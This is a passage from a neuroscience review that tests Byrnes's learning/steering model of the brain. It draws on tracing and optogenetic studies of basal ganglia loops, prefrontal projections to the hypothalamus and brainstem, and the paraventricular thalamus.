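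They found six parallel subnetworks, one each for the mouth, the upper limb, and the trunk and lower limb, and three others that are associative, limbic and ventral striatal. Each passes through its own part of the parafascicular nucleus, a part of the thalamus that projects to both striatum and cortex. Another thalamic target, the ventromedial nucleus, also has six channels, but their separation is less complete. One channel projects to the limb and trunk regions of the secondary motor cortex together, and another projects to those regions of the primary motor and somatosensory cortex.

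The indirect pathway out of the striatum keeps signals more separate than the direct pathway does. Foster and colleagues laid a grid over each target nucleus and counted how many striatal domains sent fibres to each square. The average was 3.8 in the external pallidum, which is on the indirect pathway, and 6.5 in the reticulata, which is the target of the direct pathway.

A test in living brain slices agreed with the anatomy. The researchers made the fibres from one striatal domain sensitive to light and tagged cells that receive input from a different domain. Light affected all six tagged cells recorded in the reticulata, but only one of six in the external pallidum. The indirect pathway then rejoins the direct one in the reticulata. In another experiment, fibres from the external pallidum inhibited 10 of 14 reticulata cells that also received input from the striatum.

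The signal might still have returned to the right area of cortex but missed the cells that feed the striatum. Under the strict definition in *Open and closed loops* (Trapp, Schroll and Hamker, 2012), a closed loop must return to the same group of cells, while an open loop may end in different cells of the same area. Foster and colleagues tested something close to this. They made fibres from the mouth region of the parafascicular nucleus sensitive to light and marked the cortical cells that project to the mouth region of the striatum. Light on the fibres excited 9 of the 13 marked cells they recorded. At least for the mouth, then, the loop returns to cells that feed it, and they found similar evidence for the associative loop. The sample is small, but the result fills a gap that Alexander and colleagues had acknowledged.

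The number of divisions depends partly on how fine the analysis is. In the front half of the reticulata, the data supported either six or ten divisions. Foster and colleagues chose ten because they wanted the finest coherent division, but they accept that six may also be valid. Their algorithm assigned each source of input to a single group, although a brain region may belong to several. The six thalamic channels rest on separate tracing experiments and are less affected by this problem. The study also left out the internal pallidum, which carries much of the motor circuit in primates, so it doesn't confirm all of the 1986 scheme.

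### Crossing from one loop to another

If the loops were completely separate, it would be unclear how hunger or fear could influence a reach of the arm. In *Synaptic organisation of the basal ganglia*, Bolam, Hanley and colleagues (2000) described integrating sensorimotor, associative and limbic information as one of the major roles of the basal ganglia. One proposed route for this integration runs through the dopamine neurons.

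Haber and colleagues injected tracers into the striatum and midbrain of macaque monkeys. They found that the inner, limbic part of the striatum sends fibres to a wide range of dopamine neurons, including some that project further out in the striatum. The outer, motor part sends fibres to a narrower range, which mostly project back to it. They proposed an ascending spiral, in which limbic striatum influences the dopamine supply of associative striatum, and associative striatum in turn influences the dopamine supply of motor striatum. In the usual version, medium spiny neurons inhibit reticulata cells, which then stop inhibiting the dopamine neurons that project to the next region out. Researchers have used the spiral to explain how a deliberate action becomes a habit, since control of a practised action seems to shift outwards through the striatum. Many reviews repeat the idea, although *Striatal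 insights* treats it as a hypothesis.

The original evidence was that fibres and cell bodies overlap, which does not prove that the cells connect. Ambrosi and Lerner therefore tested the connections in mice in *Striatonigrostriatal circuit architecture for disinhibition of dopamine signaling* (2022). Using a virus that crosses synapses, they made reticulata cells sensitive to light only if those cells received input from a chosen part of the striatum. They then recorded from dopamine neurons that projected to the same part or to a different one. They tested whether the light produced an inhibitory current in a dopamine neuron, and separately whether it slowed the neuron's firing.

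| Circuit through the midbrain | Dopamine neurons with an inhibitory current | Dopamine neurons that slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Outer striatum back to outer (closed) | 9 of 17 | 9 of 18 |
| Inner striatum back to inner (closed) | 16 of 24 | 9 of 26 |
| Inner to outer (ascending spiral) | 15 of 30 | 0 of 23 |
| Outer to inner (descending spiral) | 13 of 29 | 1 of 26 |

"Inner" and "outer" here both refer to the upper striatum, so the experiment doesn't cover the first turn of the spiral, out of the nucleus accumbens. In the turn it does cover, the connections exist in both directions but hardly affect firing, whereas the closed circuits affect it strongly, although the currents were of similar size in all four circuits. Ambrosi and Lerner suspect that the spiral's synapses lie far out on the dopamine neurons' branches, where they have less influence on firing.

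Lesion experiments also fit the spiral poorly. If the inner region had to drive dopamine release in the outer one for habits to form, damage to the inner region should slow habit formation, but several studies found that such damage speeds it up. However, Ambrosi and Lerner used brain slices from untrained mice, and they allow that training might strengthen the silent connections. Their result is stronger evidence against the spiral as a fast route between regions than against a slow change with practice.

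The closed circuits fit Byrnes's model better than the spiral does. Each of his Thought Assessors, which are learned predictors, should receive its own teaching signal, and these results show that striatal regions mainly influence the dopamine neurons that project back to them. But each region contains very many cells, so the results provide little information about individual predictors.

In *An open cortico-basal ganglia loop allows limbic control over motor output*, Aoki, Smith and colleagues (2019) found a crossing between loops that doesn't depend on dopamine. They injected rabies virus, which travels backwards from cell to cell, into the cortex of rats. After 66 to 70 hours it had spread through the thalamus and the reticulata to the striatum. A second tracer showed where the injected area's own fibres entered the striatum.

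The virus spread from the medial prefrontal cortex, which was treated as the start of the limbic loop, to only the inner and lower parts of the striatum, close to where the prefrontal fibres end. It spread from the primary motor cortex to the whole striatum, although the motor cortex projects to only the outer part. The limbic striatum can therefore send signals to the motor cortex, but the motor striatum doesn't send them to the medial prefrontal cortex by this pathway. Further tracing located the crossing between the loops in the inner part of the reticulata, which projects mainly to thalamic cells of the limbic loop but also to some that serve the motor cortex.

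The researchers then tested whether the route works in living mice. They used light to activate striatal fibres in the reticulata and counted the cortical cells whose firing changed 5 to 35 milliseconds later. Fibres from the limbic striatum affected 56 of 158 cells in the medial prefrontal cortex and 18 of 154 in the motor cortex. Fibres from the motor striatum affected 44 of 189 cells in the motor cortex but only 4 of 159 in the medial prefrontal cortex. The limbic fibres thus affected about half as large a share of motor cortex cells as the motor fibres did, and the influence between loops ran almost entirely from limbic to motor. Light activates many fibres at once, which may never happen naturally, so these proportions show what the connection can do but not how much an animal uses it.

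Aoki and colleagues describe their results as mostly closed loops with one open route between them, which fits the six subnetworks in the mouse. Earlier virus-tracing studies in monkeys had also found a path from the lower striatum to the motor cortex. The old funnel model was therefore partly right, because all parts of the striatum can reach the motor cortex, though most of their output returns to their own loops.

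### Loops that begin in the brainstem

Loops through the basal ganglia can also begin outside the cortex. McHaffie, Stanford and colleagues (2005), in *Subcortical loops through the basal ganglia*, argued that older loops connect the basal ganglia with the brainstem. In their main example, the superior colliculus excites cells in the thalamus, which excite the striatum. The striatum inhibits the reticulata, which inhibits the superior colliculus. Unlike in the cortical loops, the thalamus comes before the striatum, and the output nucleus projects directly back to the colliculus, where the loop began. The two inhibitory steps still cancel, so a signal from the colliculus can release the colliculus from inhibition.

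McHaffie and colleagues distinguish up to three such loops from the colliculus. One starts in its upper layers, which receive only visual signals, and two start in its deeper layers, which also receive signals about sound, touch and pain. They list other brainstem structures that probably have loops of their own, including the periaqueductal grey, which helps organise defensive behaviour. For most of these, anatomists had traced the individual links but had not shown that the loops stay separate from one another.

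They explain the shared design as a way to select between competing actions. An animal may have reasons both to approach something and to flee from it, but it has only one set of muscles. In their account, each competing system sends an excitatory "bid" to the basal ganglia, which constantly inhibit all the systems and release the one with the strongest bid. Computer models of the basal ganglia built on this principle can select between actions, and one has controlled a mobile robot. Bids from the cortex and the brainstem can also reinforce each other, for example when the frontal eye fields, a cortical area for eye movement, and the colliculus both send bids to look at the same place.

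These loops are relevant to Byrnes's argument that the genome can't preset a predictor's connections. The striatum receives signals from the cortex, but also signals that start in the superior colliculus, where Byrnes places innate detectors. The genome could in principle attach a useful response to the colliculus's signals before any learning. McHaffie and colleagues' anatomy doesn't show that it does, and the striatum might learn what these signals mean just as it learns what signals from the cortex mean. Still, if the striatum learns from scratch, the reason can't be that all its inputs come from areas that learn from scratch.

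### The proposed boundary laid over the loop

Byrnes places the cortex and striatum in the learning subsystem. The reticulata belongs to the steering subsystem because it is in the midbrain, and he now regards the pallidum and thalamus as mixed. Each time a signal goes around the loop, it therefore leaves the learning subsystem when it leaves the striatum and returns when it reaches the cortex. In recordings by Aoki and colleagues, the cortex typically responded to active striatal fibres in the reticulata in under 40 milliseconds, so a signal could leave the learning subsystem and return many times a second.

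Signals would cross the boundary whichever side the reticulata is on. The output nuclei, including the reticulata, project to the thalamus, which projects back to the cortex, and to brainstem structures such as the superior colliculus. If the reticulata belongs to the steering subsystem, its fibres to the thalamus carry signals back towards the learning subsystem, and if it belongs to the learning subsystem, its fibres to the colliculus cross into the steering subsystem. The second arrangement would put a brainstem nucleus in the learning subsystem, though it may look tidier because a learned command would then pass to an innate controller.

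This traffic is evidence against a narrow channel between the learning part and the steering part. Almost the whole cortex feeds the loops, and the return path has at least six channels in the mouse. Foster and colleagues also found that some cells in the mouse's motor cortex send fibres straight to the reticulata, bypassing the striatum and any predictors in it. Byrnes already allows some cortical cells to send their own predictions downwards, so he could accept this route, but it adds another set of connections to the interface.

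The two parts could do different jobs despite the crossings, with the striatum learning which actions to release and the output nuclei acting as a brake whose workings are largely fixed. Tracing studies don't establish this division. Foster and colleagues used two-month-old mice, and Ambrosi and Lerner used mice at least ten weeks old, so both mapped circuits that had already developed and had time to learn. To find out whether the output nuclei are useful before learning, researchers would have to record from them in newborn animals, or block changes at their synapses and see what the animal can no longer learn.

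Under the valence guess, valence is a single value, but the loops return to the cortex through separate channels for limbs, mouth, associative areas and limbic areas. Each channel could therefore release its own part of a plan according to its own estimate. A common value could still reach them all if many striatal cells learned the same estimate, or if the limbic loop biased the motor loop through the one-way route in the reticulata. The anatomy permits either separate estimates or a common value. Recording from several loops at once while an animal weighs up one plan would help to distinguish these possibilities, because a single valence should make the loops' estimates rise and fall together.

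## How does the prefrontal cortex reach the hypothalamus and brainstem, and what comes back?

Some cells in the prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe in front of the motor areas, send fibres directly to the hypothalamus and brainstem, bypassing the basal ganglia. In monkeys, most of these fibres come from a small group of areas, many of them on the inner wall of each hemisphere, and different areas reach different targets. The fibres that return reach more of the cortex. The hypothalamus also projects to prefrontal areas that send it almost no fibres, and several brainstem nuclei release chemicals such as noradrenaline and serotonin over much of the cortex. These connections matter to the two-subsystem model because a cortical area that connects so directly to regions controlling the body could belong to the steering subsystem.

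### Which areas send fibres down

In 1998, Öngür, An and Price traced the cortical projections to the hypothalamus in macaque monkeys. They used a retrograde tracer, which enters the ends of fibres in the hypothalamus and moves back to the cells they come from, and an anterograde tracer, which enters cells in the cortex and moves forward to where their fibres end. The cells that project to the hypothalamus are in layer five, a deep layer that is the source of most of the cortex's long fibres to the brainstem and spinal cord. Almost all of those in the prefrontal cortex are in a set of areas that Price's group calls the medial prefrontal network.

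| Prefrontal areas | Projection to the hypothalamus | Where most fibres end |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 32, on the inner wall | Heaviest | Anterior hypothalamic area and ventromedial nucleus |
| 13a, 12o and Iai, on the orbital surface above the eyes | Lighter and more selective | Lateral hypothalamus, especially its rear part |
| Rear orbital areas outside the medial network | Weak | Rear part of the lateral hypothalamus |
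| Front of the orbital surface | None found | |

Neighbouring prefrontal areas can differ sharply in their projections to the hypothalamus and brainstem. *The orbitofrontal cortex projects to the parvafox nucleus of the ventrolateral hypothalamus* contrasts area 13a, which projects to the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey, with the adjacent areas 13m and 13l, which receive signals from several senses but send almost no fibres to either structure or to the amygdala. Direct projections therefore come from only some prefrontal areas, and most of the prefrontal cortex can influence the hypothalamus only through other areas.

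The fibres are also nearly absent from some parts of the hypothalamus. Öngür, An and Price found almost none among the cell bodies of the arcuate nucleus, which contains the hunger neurons that Byrnes uses as an example of innate circuitry. They found the same in the suprachiasmatic nucleus, which keeps the body's daily rhythm, and in the supraoptic and paraventricular nuclei, which release hormones. This would suit a model in which the cortex informs innate circuits without controlling the cells that sense the body's needs. But many fibres run along the borders of these nuclei and may contact dendrites, the receiving branches of cells, that extend outside the nuclei. *Medial prefrontal cortex (A32 and A25) projections in the common marmoset* reports fibres from both areas in the paraventricular nucleus, so the gap may not exist in all primates.

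The periaqueductal grey, the tissue around the fluid-filled canal of the midbrain, receives fibres from much the same network. Its cells form long columns. Stimulating the lateral and dorsolateral columns makes an animal fight or flee, whereas stimulating the ventrolateral column makes it go still and lowers its blood pressure. *Prefrontal cortical projections to longitudinal columns in the midbrain periaqueductal gray* (1998) found that, in macaques, the orbital areas project mainly to the ventrolateral column, while areas 9 and 24b, higher on the inner wall, project mainly to the lateral one. Areas 25 and 32 project mainly to the dorsolateral column. The cortex can therefore reach circuits for active and passive defence by separate routes.

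Prefrontal fibres extend as far as the lower brainstem, where the autonomic nuclei control the heart, blood vessels and gut. Colorado State University's *New study reveals cortical-to-brainstem circuit that reduces stress* reports that a cortical projection to the area containing neurons that produce adrenaline and noradrenaline reduces stress. Another descending pathway has the opposite effect. TheScienceBreaker's *Where mind meets body* reports that some cortical neurons in rats become active under psychological stress and excite the dorsomedial hypothalamus, which controls autonomic responses.

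In people, researchers have mostly had to rely on functional connectivity, the statistical dependence between the activity of two regions. *Functional Architecture of the Human Hypothalamus*, a 2025 study that used a very strong 7-tesla scanner, found that activity throughout the hypothalamus was correlated with that in medial and lateral prefrontal areas, the cingulate cortex and the insula, a fold of cortex that represents the body's internal state. The correlations with prefrontal and insular areas were strongest for the anterior hypothalamus, which agrees with tracing in animals. The correlation with lateral prefrontal areas fits the tracing less well, since these areas send few fibres to the hypothalamus in monkeys. It could come from fibres running from the hypothalamus to these areas or from indirect routes.

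Another 2025 imaging study, *Regional hypothalamic resting state connectivity with limbic structures*, found no correlation between activity in the ventromedial nucleus and the cortex, although this nucleus is one of the main targets of areas 25 and 32 in macaques. The connections may be different in people. But the nucleus is also very small, which makes its activity hard to measure, and two connected regions need not show correlated activity at rest. The human data broadly fit the monkey anatomy but can't establish which connections exist or which direction they run.

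### Tracing back from the adrenal gland

Tracers of this kind stop at the end of a single cell, so they can't show which parts of the cortex influence an organ through a chain of cells. In *Motor, cognitive, and affective areas of the cerebral cortex influence the adrenal medulla*, Dum, Levinthal and Strick (2016) used rabies virus to trace such a chain in monkeys. They injected the virus into the adrenal medulla, the adrenaline-releasing inner part of the gland above each kidney. As in the tracing of the basal ganglia loops, the virus travels backwards from cell to cell, and the time between injection and the animal's death determines how many synapses it crosses. In one set of rat experiments, the virus took an average of 82 hours to infect a third set of cells, about 92 for a fourth and about 99 for a fifth.

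| Set of infected cells | Where they are |
|---|---|
| First | Spinal cord, with fibres that enter the adrenal medulla |
| Second | Spinal cord, brainstem and hypothalamus |
| Third | Many places, including layer five of the cortex |
| Fourth | Cells that project to the third set, including others in the cortex |

The shortest route from the cortex therefore has only one cell between the cortical neuron and the spinal neuron that controls the gland. Dum and colleagues found many cortical areas that control the adrenal medulla. Other researchers had expected one or two, according to the University of Pittsburgh Brain Institute, where the team worked. The largest group was a network of motor areas in the frontal lobe, including those that prepare and carry out movements. A smaller group was in the medial prefrontal cortex, including parts of the anterior cingulate that contribute to cognition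 and emotion. *The mind–body problem* (Dum, Levinthal and Strick, 2019) divided these areas into three networks, for movement, cognition and affect.

The size of the motor contribution makes sense if the same plan that moves the legs also prepares the heart and blood vessels for the effort. For the two-subsystem model, this contribution means that access to an innate bodily response isn't confined to a few visceral areas. Byrnes allows that some cortical cells act as Thought Assessors. If the cells found in the adrenal tracing are among them, cortical Thought Assessors could be numerous and widespread.

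Rabies tracing shows that a chain of connections exists, which direction it runs and roughly how many synapses it has. It can't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell, or whether the animal ever uses it. The number of infected cells in an area is also a poor measure of influence, because a few strong synapses can matter more than many weak ones. The method also doesn't show that the cells are dedicated to the adrenal medulla. A neuron in the motor cortex might send one general signal to the heart, gut and adrenal glands. An area that appears uninfected may just be more synapses away, and the virus might reach it given more time.

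In rats, Dum and colleagues found that the cortical influence on the adrenal medulla comes largely from motor areas. The cortical areas that provide most of the cognitive control in monkeys appear to be absent in rats, members of the team write in *Calling an Illness “Psychosomatic” Doesn’t Mean It’s Imaginary*, in Scientific American. Although rodents do have direct prefrontal projections to the hypothalamus and brainstem, experiments on rodents may underestimate how much the primate prefrontal cortex can affect the body.

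### Changing behaviour through a single projection

Tracing can't show what the fibres do, so researchers have switched individual projections on or off in rodents. In *A prefrontal cortex–brainstem neuronal projection that controls response to behavioural challenge*, Warden, Selimbeyoglu and colleagues (2012) studied the path to the dorsal raphe, a brainstem nucleus whose neurons release serotonin. They placed rats in a tank of water with no way out, where rats alternate between kicking and floating. They recorded each kick using a magnet on a hind paw and a coil around the tank.

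Recordings from 160 neurons in the rat medial prefrontal cortex showed that their activity didn't simply follow movement. Twenty-three of the neurons had an unexpected pattern. One, for example, fired readily while the rat sat still in a familiar cage but went quiet when the rat floated in a tank of water. Across the recorded population, firing tended to change before the rat began to kick, so it might have contributed to the decision to struggle.

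The researchers then made excitatory prefrontal cells sensitive to light. Shining light on the cell bodies in the cortex had no detectable effect, but shining it on the cells' fibres in the dorsal raphe made the rats kick much more until the light went off.

| Light on | Kicking in the tank | Movement in an open arena |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cell bodies | No change | No change |
| Prefrontal fibres in the dorsal raphe | Increase | No change |
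| Cell bodies in the dorsal raphe | Increase | Increase |

Light on fibres can send impulses back to the cortex and out along other branches. To check for this, Warden and colleagues blocked glutamate receptors in the dorsal raphe, and the light no longer increased kicking. Inhibiting the fibres made the rats kick less, so this projection to the raphe also contributes to normal struggling. Stimulating prefrontal fibres that run to the lateral habenula, a small nucleus near the thalamus, made the rats struggle less. Light on the cell bodies may have had no effect because it activated projections with opposing effects.

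The function of a prefrontal cell in this experiment therefore depended on where its fibre went. This fits the idea that the cortex sends signals through many separate channels better than the idea that it sends a single general command. It also limits what researchers can infer from the activity of a whole cortical area.

Franklin and colleagues (2017) studied the projection from the medial prefrontal cortex to the dorsal periaqueductal grey in mice. They used social defeat, in which a mouse repeatedly loses encounters with an aggressive one. Defeat weakened the functional connectivity between the two regions, and inhibiting the projection had the same effects on behaviour as defeat. In Neuroscience News' *Neural Connection Keeps Instincts in Check*, Cornelius Gross, who led the work, describes the projection as a way for the cortex to restrain instincts that the brainstem drives.

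In *Dopamine enhances signal-to-noise ratio in cortical-brainstem encoding of aversive stimuli*, Vander Weele, Siciliano and colleagues (2018) activated prefrontal cells that project to the same region, and the animals became defensive and avoided the place where the cells were activated. If the projection were only a brake, activating it should have made them less defensive. The two groups may have affected different cells within the projection, or strong artificial stimulation may have effects that natural activity doesn't. Either way, "brake" probably doesn't describe the whole pathway.

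In a fourth experiment, reported in *Cortical ensembles orchestrate social competition through hypothalamic outputs*, Padilla-Coreano, Batra and colleagues (2022) recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of mice competing for rewards. The pattern of activity across many cells predicted both an animal's social rank and its success in the competition. When the researchers stimulated the prefrontal cells that project to the lateral hypothalamus, the mice won more often. According to a summary in Brandeis University's *Nancy Padilla Coreano, PhD*, stimulation didn't change general effort, interest in food or sociability.

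The stimulation didn't affect feeding in general, so the cortical signal seems to concern competition more specifically. Otherwise, hunger could have explained the result, because the lateral hypothalamus is well known for its role in feeding and a hungrier mouse would also compete harder for food. A mouse's rank depends on which other mice it lives with, so the mouse can't know it from birth. At least some of the information in the prefrontal cortex during these contests must therefore be learned, although the experiment doesn't show exactly which of this information reaches the hypothalamus.

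### What comes back

In a 1998 study, Rempel-Clower and Barbas injected tracers into orbital, medial and lateral prefrontal areas of rhesus monkeys to map connections in both directions. Every area they examined received fibres from the hypothalamus, mostly from its rear part. The fibres descending to the hypothalamus came mainly from orbital and medial areas. *Topological atlas of the hypothalamus in adult rhesus monkey* describes the connections of the anterior cingulate and rear orbital areas as the strongest and the only ones that clearly run both ways. A lateral prefrontal area, which helps to hold information in mind, thus receives signals from the hypothalamus but sends few fibres directly back.

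For medial and orbital areas, the return fibres overlap with the descending ones in parts of the hypothalamus that control autonomic functions. Byrnes's proposal requires this arrangement for innate circuits to correct the cortical cells that send them predictions. But overlap within a region doesn't show that a hypothalamic cell projects back to the particular cortical cells that contact it, or that the returning signal changes those cells' synapses, as a teaching signal would.

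Some hypothalamic cells send most of their output downwards instead. *Whole-Brain Wiring Diagram of Oxytocin System in Adult Mice* traced the neurons in the paraventricular nucleus that make oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, nursing and social behaviour, and found that they project abundantly to the midbrain and hindbrain but sparsely to the forebrain. Other signals reach the prefrontal cortex indirectly. *Prefrontal-midline thalamic circuitry in rodents* describes the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that receives fibres from the hypothalamus and brainstem and projects densely to the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. The prefrontal cortex projects back to the nucleus reuniens.

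The brain's diffuse chemical systems reach much more of the cortex. In each system, a fairly small group of cells releases a transmitter over a large area through branching fibres. Most of the cortex's noradrenaline comes from the locus coeruleus, a nucleus in the brainstem. According to *Psycho-Neuroendocrinology in the Rehabilitation Field*, noradrenaline release is lowest during sleep, rises on waking, and increases much further with unexpected events or danger. The paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus can activate the locus coeruleus directly, so a bodily emergency can quickly make the whole cortex more alert.

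The raphe nuclei, including the one that Warden and colleagues stimulated, send serotonin to the cortex, so the prefrontal cortex can influence one source of its own serotonin. Orexin helps keep the cortex awake. It comes from cells in the lateral hypothalamus that project to the cortex and also excite the locus coeruleus. People who lose most of these cells develop narcolepsy, in which they fall asleep suddenly during the day.

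These broad signals seem poorly suited to correcting individual predictions. A rise in noradrenaline everywhere at once can't by itself train one group of cells to predict a salty taste and another to predict a fright. It could change how strongly cells respond to their inputs or how fast they learn. The result would depend on which cells were active at the time, so a general signal can have specific effects.

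Vander Weele and colleagues found that dopamine in the medial prefrontal cortex made responses to unpleasant events stand out more clearly from background firing in the cells that project to the periaqueductal grey. Because this dopamine comes from midbrain neurons, those neurons can affect how clearly a cortical signal reaches another part of the midbrain. In Byrnes's division, the steering subsystem is altering the information it receives from the learning subsystem, as well as correcting it afterwards.

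### Part of the steering machinery, or a source of learned signals?

One interpretation of the descending projections is that the medial prefrontal cortex belongs to the steering part of the brain. Area 25 projects heavily to the hypothalamus and receives projections from it, and stimulating this part of the cortex changes heart rate and breathing. The anterior cingulate is only a few synapses from the adrenal medulla. If researchers classify brain areas by what they control, they have good reason to group these areas with the hypothalamus, and any boundary between the learning and steering parts would run through the cortex.

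By Byrnes's criterion, a cortical cell can control the body, for example by driving the release of adrenaline, and still belong to the learning subsystem, provided that it learns when to do so. Its projection would then be part of the interface with the steering subsystem, and the innate circuits below could still override its signal.

The experiments on adult animals fit both interpretations, because both predict that stimulating the fibres will change behaviour. Warden and colleagues' result gives some support to the idea that circuits outside the cortex operate by their own rules. Stimulating the same fibres with the same light increased kicking in water but not walking in the arena, so something other than those fibres determined the effect. That could have been an innate circuit in the brainstem or another signal from the cortex, which had information that the rat was in water.

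A cleaner test would hold the cortical signal constant and change only the state of the body. For example, researchers could stimulate the projection to the lateral hypothalamus with the same pattern of light in hungry and full mice, while recording from the hypothalamic cells and silencing the cortex's other outputs. If the cells responded differently in the two states, they would be combining the cortical signal with bodily information that reached them by another route. If they responded the same way, the hypothalamus would look more like a relay in this pathway. A difference would not show whether the cortical signal was learned.

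Evidence on that point has to come from animals with little experience. Stimulating the fibres in a newborn wouldn't be enough, because an innate circuit could respond sensibly to an input the cortex hadn't yet learned to use. Researchers would need to record when the projecting cells fire naturally. Suppose the cells that contact the periaqueductal grey fired selectively at a particular threat the first time an animal met it, and silencing them abolished a useful defence. If their response also didn't depend on a signal from an innate detector elsewhere, such as the superior colliculus, that would be strong evidence that this piece of cortex contains innate steering content.

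If the cells instead began with useless responses and acquired useful ones through experience, Byrnes's classification would gain support. Blocking the return signals from the hypothalamus or brainstem could then show whether the cells learn from those signals. If they do, the cells should keep firing during the block but fail to learn when to fire, while the innate subcortical defence should still work when a threat triggers it directly. A failure to learn wouldn't be decisive if the block also made the animal drowsy, a real risk when blocking noradrenaline or orexin, so the experiment would have to interrupt the return fibres to one cortical area and leave the rest of the cortex awake.

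## How does the paraventricular thalamus pass on the state of the body?

The paraventricular thalamus (PVT) is a long, thin nucleus on the midline of the thalamus, separate from the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus. It receives signals about hunger, arousal and stress from the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it excites cells in the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the cortex. These connections suggest that it carries signals from the steering subsystem to the learning subsystem. It also receives input from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, and experiments show that it carries learned information too.

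### Inputs and outputs

In 2005, Ann Kelley, Brian Baldo and Wayne Pratt proposed that the hypothalamus, PVT and striatum form an axis through which the body's need for energy affects the pursuit of food. Later reviews keep the axis but add to it. Penzo and Gao (2021), in *The paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus*, stress that PVT activity depends on signals about the body's internal state and on prior experience. Kirouac (2021), in *The Paraventricular Nucleus of the Thalamus as an Integrating and Relay Node*, gives the cortex a larger role, proposing that the PVT combines cortical signals about threats with arousal signals from the hypothalamus, amplifies them and sends them to circuits that organise defence.

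The main inputs, mostly known from rats and mice, are as follows.

| Source | Signals it probably carries |
|---|---|
| Arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus | Hunger |
| Lateral hypothalamus, including its orexin cells | Arousal and metabolic state |
| Dorsomedial hypothalamus | Arousal and stress |
| Parabrachial nucleus and periaqueductal grey, in the brainstem | Pain and the state of the internal organs |
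| Locus coeruleus, in the brainstem | Stress |
| Prelimbic and infralimbic areas, on the inner wall of the prefrontal cortex | Learned cues and threats |
| Insular cortex and ventral subiculum (an output area of the hippocampus) | Stress and possible threats |

The PVT projects most densely to the shell of the nucleus accumbens and to two parts of the extended amygdala, the central amygdala and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. It projects more weakly to the prelimbic, infralimbic and insular cortex, the ventral subiculum and the basolateral amygdala. These cortical areas project to the same parts of the accumbens and extended amygdala, so the PVT can influence cells there both directly and through the cortical areas. If Byrnes is right about where most visceral predictors lie, the PVT sends much of its output to them.

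Reviewers disagree about which inputs to the PVT matter most. Kirouac relies on tracing experiments, in which the cortical inputs often look stronger than those from the hypothalamus and brainstem. McGinty and Otis (2020), in *Heterogeneity in the Paraventricular Thalamus*, conclude that the hypothalamus controls the PVT's activity more deeply and widely than the prefrontal cortex does. Both could be right, because a small group of cells can have a large effect if each contacts many PVT neurons or contacts them strongly.

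### From hunger neurons to the insular cortex

The best-studied bodily signal in the PVT starts with the hunger neurons of the arcuate nucleus, called AgRP neurons after a protein they make. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* reports that adult mice stop eating when these neurons are removed. It also reports that fed mice start to eat within minutes when the neurons are activated, and eat about as much as mice that have fasted overnight.

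Livneh, Ramesh and colleagues (2017), in *Homeostatic circuits selectively gate food cue responses in insular cortex*, traced the effect of these neurons to the cortex. They trained mice to recognise pictures, one of which meant that food was available. The insular cortex lies on the side of the mouse's brain, where an ordinary microscope can't image it, so they implanted a tiny prism beside it. Cells in the insular cortex contained a sensor that glows when calcium enters an active neuron, which let the researchers record many individual cells while the mice looked at the pictures.

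| State of the mouse | Insular response to the food picture | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Many cells respond | Responds to the picture |
| Fed until full | Response disappears | Little interest |
| Fed until full, with AgRP neurons activated | Response returns | Responds again and seeks food |

In hungry mice, cells were more likely to respond to the food picture than to the other pictures, and the cells that did rarely responded to anything else. According to Lab Manager's *Scientists Reveal a Key Link between Brain Circuits Governing Hunger and Cravings*, the mice needed these cells to act on the picture.

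The third condition separates the state of the body from the hypothalamic signal about it. The mice still had full stomachs, and several satiety signals from the body reach the insular cortex, but activating the AgRP neurons restored the hungry pattern. Livneh and colleagues describe this as bypassing the satiety signals. The insular response to food pictures therefore depends heavily on input from the hypothalamus, even when other signals to the cortex indicate that the animal is full.

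The researchers mapped connections and manipulated individual pathways to trace the route from the AgRP neurons to the PVT, then to the basolateral amygdala and the insular cortex. The first connection is inhibitory, because AgRP neurons release GABA. Hunger should therefore quieten at least some PVT cells and reduce the excitation they send to the amygdala. The hypothesis in the project's grant summary on Grantome is that AgRP neurons change cortical responses in this way. It's less clear how reduced excitation would help signals about a food picture reach the cortex. Perhaps the PVT normally drives amygdala cells that suppress responses to food, and hunger removes this suppression.

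Other feeding experiments partly support the idea that hunger signals inhibit the PVT. The zona incerta, a strip of tissue below the thalamus, sends inhibitory fibres to the PVT. Activating them makes mice eat sooner than activating the AgRP fibres in the PVT does, and repeated activation leads to overeating and weight gain. Exciting the PVT from another nearby nucleus reduces eating. However, some PVT cells detect low glucose themselves, and stimulating those that project to the accumbens increases the pursuit of sugar. The PVT therefore also senses the body's state directly, and more activity in it doesn't always mean less hunger.

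The hunger signal appears to determine whether a learned cue has an effect. A mouse must learn that a particular picture means food, but it doesn't have to learn to be hungry. Livneh and colleagues' result fits the idea of a steering signal that travels through the PVT and changes how the learning subsystem uses what it has learned. The PVT cells would not need to carry any information about the picture.

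Hunger also reaches the learning subsystem by other routes. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (2026) describes one through the midbrain's dopamine neurons. The PVT route may be specialised for food at a distance. In fed mice, activating AgRP fibres in the PVT makes the smell of food attractive, but activating AgRP fibres in the other regions tested doesn't.

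### Salience and the rate of learning

If the PVT only reported the state of the body, a new sound or a missing reward shouldn't affect it much. Zhu, Nachtrab and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Salience Processing in Paraventricular Thalamus Gates Associative Learning*, found that it responds strongly to both. They recorded the combined activity of many PVT cells through an optical fibre, and the firing of single cells with electrodes, as SIAT's *Scientists Uncover Key Brain Mechanism in Salience Processing* (2018) explains. (SIAT is a research institute in Shenzhen where part of the team worked.)

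Cells in the paraventricular thalamus responded to unfamiliar stimuli, to rewards and punishments, to cues that predicted either, and to the absence of an expected reward. Stronger stimuli produced larger responses, and the responses changed with the animal's bodily state and surroundings. Zhu and colleagues interpret these responses as signaling salience, or how much an event matters to the animal at that moment, whether good or bad.

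Zhu and colleagues then inhibited the PVT's responses during training. The animals had trouble learning that a cue predicted something pleasant or unpleasant. They also had trouble learning that a cue no longer predicted a reward, which is called extinction. The researchers therefore argue that the PVT gates learning.

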